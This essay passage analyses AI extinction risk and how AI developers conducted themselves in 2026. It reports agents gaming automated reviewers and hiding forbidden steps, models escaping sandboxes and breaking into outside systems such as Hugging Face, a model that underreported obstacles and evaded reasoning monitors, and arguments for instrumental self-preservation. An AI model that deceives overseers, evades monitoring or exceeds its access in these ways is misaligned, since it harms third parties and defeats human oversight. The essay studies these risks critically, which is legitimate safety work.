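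Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that alignment has to work on the first try, because a failed attempt with a superintelligence would leave nobody able to try again. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts this with building bridges, which people have done thousands of times. It also accuses AI executives of lacking even a mildly detailed plan for difficulties that researchers have known about for more than a decade.

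One objection is that developers will build many weaker systems before they build a superintelligence, and can learn from each one's failures. Those lessons may not carry over, because the good behaviour of a system that is unable to take over doesn't show how it would behave if it could. An intelligence explosion would also leave much less time to learn between generations of systems. The objection is therefore stronger if progress is gradual.

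### Evidence that developers can reduce alignment failures

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, its fellows programme and UC Berkeley. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on small open models of roughly two to seven billion parameters.

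Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the untreated model and perfect performance it closed. The agents never saw the test examples. They worked on three to five benchmarks at once, and because the score was a geometric mean, a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged general ability, and they held out another benchmark that the agents did not know about.

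On that hidden benchmark, the leading method did better than the untreated model on all ten failures. The improvements mostly held in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and they carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In week-long runs on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, agents reduced all ten failures together.

The agents also did better than people. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the comparison was uneven, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge biases it upwards.

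The study weakens the claim that training can only hide bad behaviour, since the improvements extended to tests that nobody had optimised for. It provides much less evidence about a treacherous turn, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that public benchmarks can measure. They contrast these with tasks in which flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's errors pass, and detecting a superintelligence's concealed goals would be one of those tasks. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise, so the choice of tests matters even for failures that researchers understand well.

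Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, which they excluded. A few agents had concealed a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data, to get past the automated reviewer. The rate is low, but it includes only the cheating that the monitoring detected.

Anthropic rates the alignment risk of its current models as low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, assessed the more capable Claude Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk" and found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes a qualification that the risk is very low but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. In an earlier assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible" and said it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals.

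These ratings fit Hubinger's view that present models carry little risk, but they are the developer's judgements of its own products. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the "very low" verdict for that model is stronger than the evidence supports. The model may recognise that it is being tested, and the models that judge its behaviour are very similar to it. The post does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Even a fully justified rating would concern a system that cannot take over, and would not show that the same training methods will work on one that can.

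### Why different goals can favour the same behaviour

An unintended goal need not be dangerous, and most possible goals have nothing to do with hurting people. The worry comes from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named **instrumental convergence**, the idea that many different final goals favour the same intermediate steps. A system with almost any ambitious goal, even one that sounds as harmless as proving theorems, can achieve more of it with more money, computing power and influence. It will usually achieve less if someone switches it off or gives it another goal.

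A simple calculation shows why the pattern might be common. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets a system choose among 99 others. If its goals rank the hundred outcomes at random, there is a 99% chance that its favourite requires staying on. Turner and colleagues proved more general results in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), for agents that act optimally in a standard mathematical model of decision-making.

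However, real AI systems do not act optimally, and developers do not choose their goals at random. They can train a system to accept shutdown, or to finish a small task and stop. A system asked to tidy a spreadsheet would have little reason to take over the world. Proponents of the argument reply that developers are trying to build agents for longer and more open-ended projects, such as research, in which extra resources are useful and interruptions set back the work. The earlier problem also applies to shutdown training, since a system might learn to accept shutdown only when people are watching.

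Natural selection is another possible source of self-preservation. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that natural selection would favour AI systems that put their own survival first. This could happen without any system working out that survival is useful, but many systems would have to compete and spread.

Christiano thinks recent incidents show that the danger is no longer only theoretical. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two authors disclaim any special knowledge of AI, sees little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition. It attributes their tactics to learning and doubts that AI is about to act in its own interests. But Christiano is worried about learned tactics. A chess program has no volition in any ordinary sense, yet it reliably defends its king because doing so helps it win. Instrumental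 convergence requires only this kind of consistent pursuit of an outcome. The article's doubts are more persuasive against inferring a lasting ambition to rule from one incident, which provides no evidence of such an ambition.

### How it could gain power

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He expects that automated research could soon produce billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything and think much faster. Their advantages would include hacking, persuasion and weapons development.

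Scribner cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which found that current systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. He writes that they would have to get much better at tasks such as planning over long periods, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that greater intelligence would bring such power. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades as people learned to use them. Businesses and governments adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, and they can limit a system's access, monitor it and keep ways of stopping it. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's environment. Humans owe most of their power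 to technology rather than to their brains, and they will have AI tools too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system that pursued its instructions destructively would fail in minor roles long before anyone trusted it with an important one.

This objection is serious because it applies even to a brilliant system, which might still lack factories, money, legal authority and people willing to obey it. It also points to the safeguards around a model, which developers can improve without first solving alignment.

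Narayanan and Kapoor's account works less well inside the AI companies, where adoption has been fast, as the rising use of coding agents at OpenAI shows. An intelligence explosion there would not have to wait for hospitals and banks to buy the product. The Hugging Face attack also showed that agents can gain access nobody has given them, although breaking into a computer platform is very far from governing a country. And a system that understood its position might perform well in minor roles to get more important ones. Their account is more convincing about the ordinary pace of change than about a system deliberately trying to get around it.

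### Whether people would notice and stop it

People have so far been able to stop AI systems that misbehaved. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that the situation "is still controllable, and it can be managed" (*Doomsday tech*, Prothom Alo). Pauses at OpenAI after the 2026 incidents partly support him. But stopping a system requires noticing what it is doing, and Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that OpenAI's agents had penetrated outside computer systems without the company's researchers knowing.

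Christiano argues in his lectures that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course that an attempted takeover would. It mainly lacked agents that saw humans as obstacles and wanted to take over completely. One could reply that those are the most important parts of a takeover, but even without them the attack showed that present monitoring can miss coordinated action by systems much weaker than a superintelligence.

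*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) excerpts an interview in which Christiano said that risk assessment and governance are probably too immature to notice when things are starting to go wrong. Even a timely warning might not be enough. If a company built very powerful AI and held it back for safety reasons, Christiano thinks there would be a good chance that someone would steal the system or the methods for making it. This risk makes a late pause harder than an early one, and it is part of his case for improving security before the danger is acute.

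Loss of control might also happen too gradually for anyone to say when it happened. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes work by the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon on how AI could erode human agency over time. In this scenario, people hand over one decision after another, perhaps for good reasons each time, and no system has to deceive or attack them. This route to disempowerment is plausible and avoids many of the objections to a sudden takeover. But it gives much less reason to expect extinction, because people who gradually come to depend on AI may live very comfortably.

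### Why killing everyone is much harder than killing many

A catastrophe can be worse than any in history and still leave most people alive. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people now living would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study from the research organisation RAND, therefore considered only the death of every human. Lead author Michael Vermeer described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to refute it. They examined whether AI could cause human extinction, without considering whether it would try to.

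They concluded that nuclear war would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors. They considered engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, although isolated communities would be a major obstacle. Ordinary climate change would leave some habitable places, but deliberately heating the planet far more could in principle leave none. None of these scenarios could happen by accident, and all would be immensely difficult to bring about.

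According to Scientific American, the team found that AI would need four things:

- an objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to conceal its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without human support, since it would have to pursue the survivors after society collapsed.

If it lacked any of these, the attempt would fail. Vermeer still thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes shutting down AI development because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

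The requirement that AI aim at extinction is the most questionable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans would die chiefly because a superintelligence would have other uses for the planet and would not care what happened to them. People have driven many species to extinction by clearing land, though extinction was not their goal. Christiano also says that many people might die after a takeover because humans could no longer keep their environment habitable. RAND's three routes do not cover an AI-run industry that slowly makes the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect.

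The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy and research group, made a different complaint in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that an AI could take control with relatively few deaths and bring about extinction later, by any means and at any speed. Conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands, for example, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population. A commenter on the post adds that past genocides show how easily those in control can kill a population.

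This is a good reply to the idea that an AI would have to kill everyone in a single campaign while billions resist. It also makes extinction depend more on the AI's goals after it has won. The occupiers of the Netherlands wanted a working country, and an AI that still relied on human labour would have a similar reason to keep people alive.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has a more general reason to distrust any list of routes to extinction. He told AFP that chimpanzees could probably not name all the ways people might exterminate them. He was not responding to RAND, but his point applies to its study of three known threats, which cannot rule out others that a superior intelligence might devise.

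Russell's comparison also does not establish that an unknown route exists. A commenter on the Observatory's post argued that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for a concrete example. If failure to find a workable route never counts against the argument, no investigation could lower the estimated probability of extinction. RAND's difficulties should therefore lower that estimate somewhat, though less for a true superintelligence than for systems only moderately more capable than people.

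An AI that had won might still spare people if it lost little by doing so. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation spreading through space could leave the planet alone and give up almost nothing. Yudkowsky replied to this argument in a 2024 essay that rich people do not give strangers money merely because they would hardly miss it. To spare humans for this reason, a superintelligence would have to care about them at least slightly. It might, given how much human writing goes into its training, but nobody knows how to guarantee even that. It would also begin on Earth, where the nearest resources would be the ones humans depend on.

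Christiano's conclusion is more guarded, partly because the AI's motives are uncertain. In his November lectures he considered it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during or shortly after a takeover, and said that even if they survived, human self-determination would end. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks and biological threats but sees no credible scenario for extinction in the near term, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, argues more broadly that extinction may seem unlikely but that nobody can rule it out.

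Hubinger's estimate covers only the next ten years, which makes RAND's requirement that AI be able to carry on without people especially demanding. Machines would have to run power stations, mines and chip factories, or replace them with something better, before the last human died. If AI took over but still needed human labour for decades, Christiano could be right about permanent loss of control, yet the event Hubinger estimates would not have happened by 2036.

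## What the developers knew, promised and did

The developers have left a long public record of what their executives said about the danger, what the companies promised to do about it, and how they reacted when their own models began breaking into other people's computers. Because of this record, awareness of the risk and departure from reasonable conduct are the two parts of the recklessness test that outsiders can best check.

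### What executives knew

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind accepted in 2023 that AI might cause extinction, and the warnings have since become more specific. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In July he had joined more than 1,000 tech employees in asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, Prothom Alo reported.

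Some critics think these warnings are advertising, meant to raise the companies' valuations and attract regulation that favours them. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* mentioned this suspicion but countered that dozens of insiders had sounded increasingly frightened over months of conversations. If the critics were right, the charge of recklessness would be weaker, because executives who privately thought AI was safe would be deceiving the public but not consciously disregarding a danger.

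Anthropic also included its warning in its S-1, the prospectus a company must file before selling shares to the American public. Investors can sue if an S-1 misleads them about the risks. In its S-1, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic described concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without enough safeguards and oversight. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, points out that the company acknowledged such concerns even "within our organization".

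Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, while SpaceX, which owns xAI, used 38 pages for its own. A few admissions about safety testing matter more than the length. Anthropic wrote that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) quoted an earlier draft, which warned that models may detect when Anthropic is evaluating them and that this creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Models do a growing share of Anthropic's research, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported the company's concern that later models could inherit flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

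Lawyers put remote dangers into a prospectus because leaving one out can be expensive and including it costs little, so the mention of existential risk is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. If anything, the filing probably understates their concern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic is trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible. The admissions about testing are more damaging because they are specific. Anthropic has told investors it may not be able to measure its models' alignment, so it can't put much weight on its own finding that they are safe.

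Mowshowitz also considers recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan in the filing, since Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals without such self-improvement. In June, Anthropic had linked the same process to a greater risk of losing control.

OpenAI has put off its own share listing until 2027, but it has made a comparable admission. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI wrote that during research "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it relies heavily on confining and monitoring its models. The leaders of both companies know about the risk and know that their main tools for reducing it are unreliable.

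### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It required stricter protections against theft and misuse as a model's capabilities became more dangerous. If Anthropic's models became too dangerous for its existing protections, the company would have to stop training more powerful ones until it had improved the protections. This was meant to give staff a reason to build protections early, because a delay would hold up the whole company.

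This had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

But the promise was never as firm as many people thought. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Substack, points out that the original text called the pause "implicit" and let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. Staff seem to have thought the policy was binding. One longtime critic says employees told him more than a dozen times that it "binds them to a mast".

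Anthropic loosened the policy in stages. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced some numerical limits with more qualitative ones, and within a week SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic accuses Anthropic of dropping other commitments without saying so plainly, including commitments to plan for a pause and to define each safety level before training models at the level below.

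Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the pledge to halt development if Anthropic could not control the risks. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead promised to publish roadmaps of its planned safety work and regular risk reports. It argued that pausing alone would let less cautious rivals dominate the industry, making it less safe overall. The policy has since changed again, and *who elected anthropic*, another critical Substack post, says it had reached version 3.3.

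Strictly speaking, Anthropic did not break its word, since it had reserved the right to revise the policy and published the change. Withdrawing a promise it no longer meant to keep was also more honest than leaving it on paper. But a commitment to stop matters most when stopping is hardest, and Anthropic gave this one up just as its models were approaching the capabilities that had prompted it. Competition was fiercer by 2026, but the argument about rivals was not new, since Anthropic already had less cautious rivals when it made the promise in 2023.

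### OpenAI's Critical threshold and GPT-6 Astra

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share.

OpenAI's main safety policy is the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version set two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model was High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI had to have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model was Critical if it could open up new routes to severe harm. OpenAI also had to have safeguards during the development of a Critical model, because the model could do damage before its release. The framework called for a halt to further development until the company had specified safeguards good enough for a Critical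 model. Like Anthropic's policy, it also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might be Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required its strictest security for all work involving Astra and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. Work that already met the new standard went ahead, while a significant number of other projects stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and began releasing it two days later with limits on its cyber abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the same day, includes alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security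 Institute and Apollo Research.

OpenAI can reasonably claim that it followed its framework, which required a halt only until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI itself decided what was adequate, in the same few weeks as it was preparing to sell the model. OpenAI also conceded in its August post that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", so the policy written for the most serious threshold proved insufficient the first time a model reached it.

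In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach High for AI self-improvement, according to the system card that Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes. Under the April 2025 definition, High means that the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical would mean full automation of AI research, or several months of progress at about five times the 2024 rate.

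### When agents reached outside systems

In 2026, agents built by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta broke into hundreds of American and Australian systems run by companies and governments, according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face in July. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests, some dating back to April.

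OpenAI had a warning before the attack on Hugging Face. In its account of the incident, OpenAI says that by 4 July its agents had disrupted an internal system badly enough to cause an outage. The security team opened an incident the next day and fixed the weaknesses it had found, and OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. The attack began on 11 July. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response.

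Restarting the tests was reckless only if the people who did it realised that the agents might break out again, and OpenAI's account does not establish that they did. If they took the outage for an ordinary security fault, they were at most negligent. Before July, the company also did not monitor every training run in which models could use tools. It has less excuse for this, because it had warned for years about the dangers of more capable models.

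OpenAI also responded badly after its models gained unintended access to Australian government websites during training and testing. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised and admitted that its response had been inadequate, according to *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*, a report on the Russian technology site The Geek. A poor response makes an intrusion worse, because the affected organisation can't look for damage until somebody tells it about the intrusion.

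By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reported on a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The reviewers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

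### What staff say about their employers

In September 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, released video testimony from current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said the developers were "racing each other, kind of blindfolded" instead of taking careful steps. According to The Jerusalem Post, contributors also said the companies celebrated people who built new models more than those who urged caution.

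Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher at OpenAI until 2024, recalled that before she left, the organisation had become more siloed and the direction of the technology harder to influence. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both companies, thinks they exaggerate how much competition limits their choices. He says their version of pacing the frontier is "don't speed up a lot", but that people doing something very dangerous should just slow down.

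Palisade sought out worried people, so the videos can't show how common these opinions are. Campbell's experience is also two years old. But a current employee has little to gain by accusing his employer of racing blindfolded, and outsiders can't easily dismiss complaints about what a company rewards, since they rarely see who gets promoted or praised. The testimony is mostly about OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Coxon judged Anthropic less harshly because he saw nobody cutting corners there.

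Anthropic's spending gives a rough idea of its priorities. In September, it said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. One week may be unrepresentative, and some safety research needs people more than chips. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the published filing, the company had $131 billion on hand but had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power.

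### The pauses, and how much they cost

The developers' best defence is that they stopped some of their work. OpenAI has stopped or held back more work than any other developer has disclosed stopping or holding back.

| When | What OpenAI stopped or held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Work resumed case by case under new controls |
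| August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Resumed after two weeks |
| August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Went ahead from 28 August |
| 20 September | Frontier training, after a model found a way out of its closed environment | Resumed on 1 October |
| Late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

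Several of the escapes happened during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results.

The September pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI's models were already training in an offline copy of the web, and the company had its own agents search for further ways out. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding it from the monitors. The agents found other previously unknown flaws, and the company used these findings to strengthen the barriers before ending the pause.

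These measures take computing power and staff time that a company would not spend if it simply disregarded the danger. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff from safety, security and research have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to stop the activity.

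But most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong, and they ended when OpenAI decided it had done enough. In eleven days, the company could strengthen containment, but it had no way to make a model stop trying to escape.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint, because the company gave up a nearly ready product while competing hard with Anthropic. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done.

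In OpenAI's own tests, the shelved model's replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI has not said how GPT-6.2 Astra compares with the shelved model, so it may still be an improvement. Even so, the company released a model that in one respect reported less fully on its work than GPT-6 Astra did, less than two months after withholding another partly because of how it reported its work. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the results, because outsiders could not make this criticism without them.

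Anthropic has also stopped some work. At the end of August it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In November it confirmed that it had delayed a stage of pretraining to strengthen safety, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios. Anthropic did all this after dropping its pledge to pause, so it can evidently stop work without the pledge, but the pledge would have given outsiders a rule to hold it to.

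In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed on its own to hosting evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. An evaluator with access to unreleased models and internal records could check claims the public now has to take on trust. METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic and its pilot review of OpenAI with Redwood show that such access can turn up things the companies had not reported, but it doesn't give evaluators the power to stop anything.

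Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down alone. Ten days after Amodei's essay, the company released a new version of its Opus model. It wrote in its prospectus that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. Releasing a model is different from training a more dangerous one, and Anthropic could have slowed its research without delaying this product, but it has not shown that it did.

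The companies may soon face a harder choice. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told Axios in November that both companies had unreleased models that were more capable than anything on the market and harder to control. The options under debate included keeping future models inside the companies and stopping the training of more advanced ones. On 22 November OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. Neither company has committed to such a limit. Keeping a model inside the company would protect people from only some dangers, as Anthropic acknowledged. The Hugging Face attack, for example, happened during internal testing.

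### Compared with whom?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, tries to compare developers in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it used public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies to gather evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and existential safety. Eight independent experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

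Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers its plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's. The index's method rewards companies that publish a lot, so a secretive developer may be somewhat safer than its grade suggests. The index supports Coxon's view that Anthropic is among the more responsible developers. But the experts graded the companies before the 2026 incidents, the pauses and the end of Anthropic's pledge, so the index can't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI behaved better in 2026.

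A place at the top of this list also doesn't show that a company acted reasonably, since a whole industry can fall short. The standard for protecting against human misuse is fairly clear. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard study of catastrophic AI risks, told the Harvard Gazette that developers of closed models have a well-developed set of safeguards, and that using all of them makes a model very secure, though not perfectly so. A developer that neglected them would have little excuse. But nobody has comparably reliable tools for preventing a model from pursuing its own goals.

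OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But the paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. OpenAI resumed frontier training three days after publishing the paper.

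By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review at each stage of development. Its own Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Airlines and nuclear operators, by contrast, have to satisfy a regulator that does not share in their profits. By those industries' standards, training possibly Critical models without a rigorous safety case is a gross departure from normal practice. OpenAI does not have such a case because it is difficult to write, but the company still needs a separate reason to train the models without one.

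## What individual extinction estimates claim

Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that all humans will die in the next decade. This estimate is easier to examine than most because it specifies both an event and a period. The computer scientist Newport quotes Hubinger's post in full in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

Few other public estimates cover the same event over the same ten years. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their* (2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told BBC Newsnight that week that 10% did not seem "an unreasonable estimate". EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reported that in October Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher who proved some of the theorems on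 power-seeking, put the chance at one in three. Turner's estimate is consistent with Hubinger's "more than 10%", which is only a minimum.

### Similar numbers for different events

Dario Amodei's 25% is his estimate of the chance that things go "really, really badly". *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026) describes the outcome as "extreme negative impacts", and Scribner gives a range of 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome". A permanent dictatorship or a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would presumably count. Amodei could therefore hold his 25% estimate and still put the chance of extinction at 2%.

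Paul Christiano's most quoted number is also larger than Hubinger's, but it covers a much milder event. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, reports that Christiano said in a lecture that he saw "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI misalignment would prevent people from going about life normally. They might be dead, enslaved, or suffering collateral damage, and collateral damage could mean a serious disruption that nearly everyone survives. In the same lecture he compared the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip, but only if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

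Marcus Williams, who works on safety oversight at OpenAI, put the chance of human extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Aaj Tak's *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?* reports that he considered both regulation and a slowdown still quite possible. His overall estimate depends on how likely he thinks it is that neither will happen, which he didn't say. Assuming he sees no extinction risk otherwise, a 40% chance of neither happening would make his overall estimate 28%, and a 15% chance would make it about 10%.

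In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He states the event clearly but sets no deadline. He thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, though the deaths could come later. He says the number is not precise and that he chose it to show that basic debates about AI safety are unresolved.

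The economist Noah Smith's estimate concerns a different cause. He told the podcast host Liron Shapira in early 2026 that he had raised it to about 10%. Shapira's *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* gives Smith's earlier figures as 0.1% for extinction and perhaps 1% for the collapse of civilisation. The new figure covers both outcomes, so it doesn't mean that his estimate for extinction alone rose a hundredfold.

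Smith worries most about a person using AI to design and release viruses. His *Updated thoughts on AI risk* describes one scenario in which a terrorist has an AI create 100 viruses, each ten times as contagious as Covid and fatal in 90% of cases. He still considers it very unlikely that a superintelligence would kill everyone for its own reasons, which is the danger that worries Hubinger. Their similar numbers therefore do not corroborate each other. If each were right about his own scenario, the total risk would be higher than either number.

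The table lists these estimates with others that people often quote. "Not stated" means that the speaker's reported remarks leave the point open.

| Speaker | Figure | Event | Period | Condition | When and where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Not stated | 9 September 2026, post on X quoted by Newport |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Not stated | September 2026, BBC Newsnight, in IBTimes Australia |
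| Alex Turner | One in three | AI kills humanity | Ten years | Not stated | 23 October 2026, summit recording, in EconoTimes |
| Marcus Williams | 70% | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | September 2026, reply on X, in Aaj Tak |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | Not stated | Not stated | 3 October 2026, essay in TIME by Irving |
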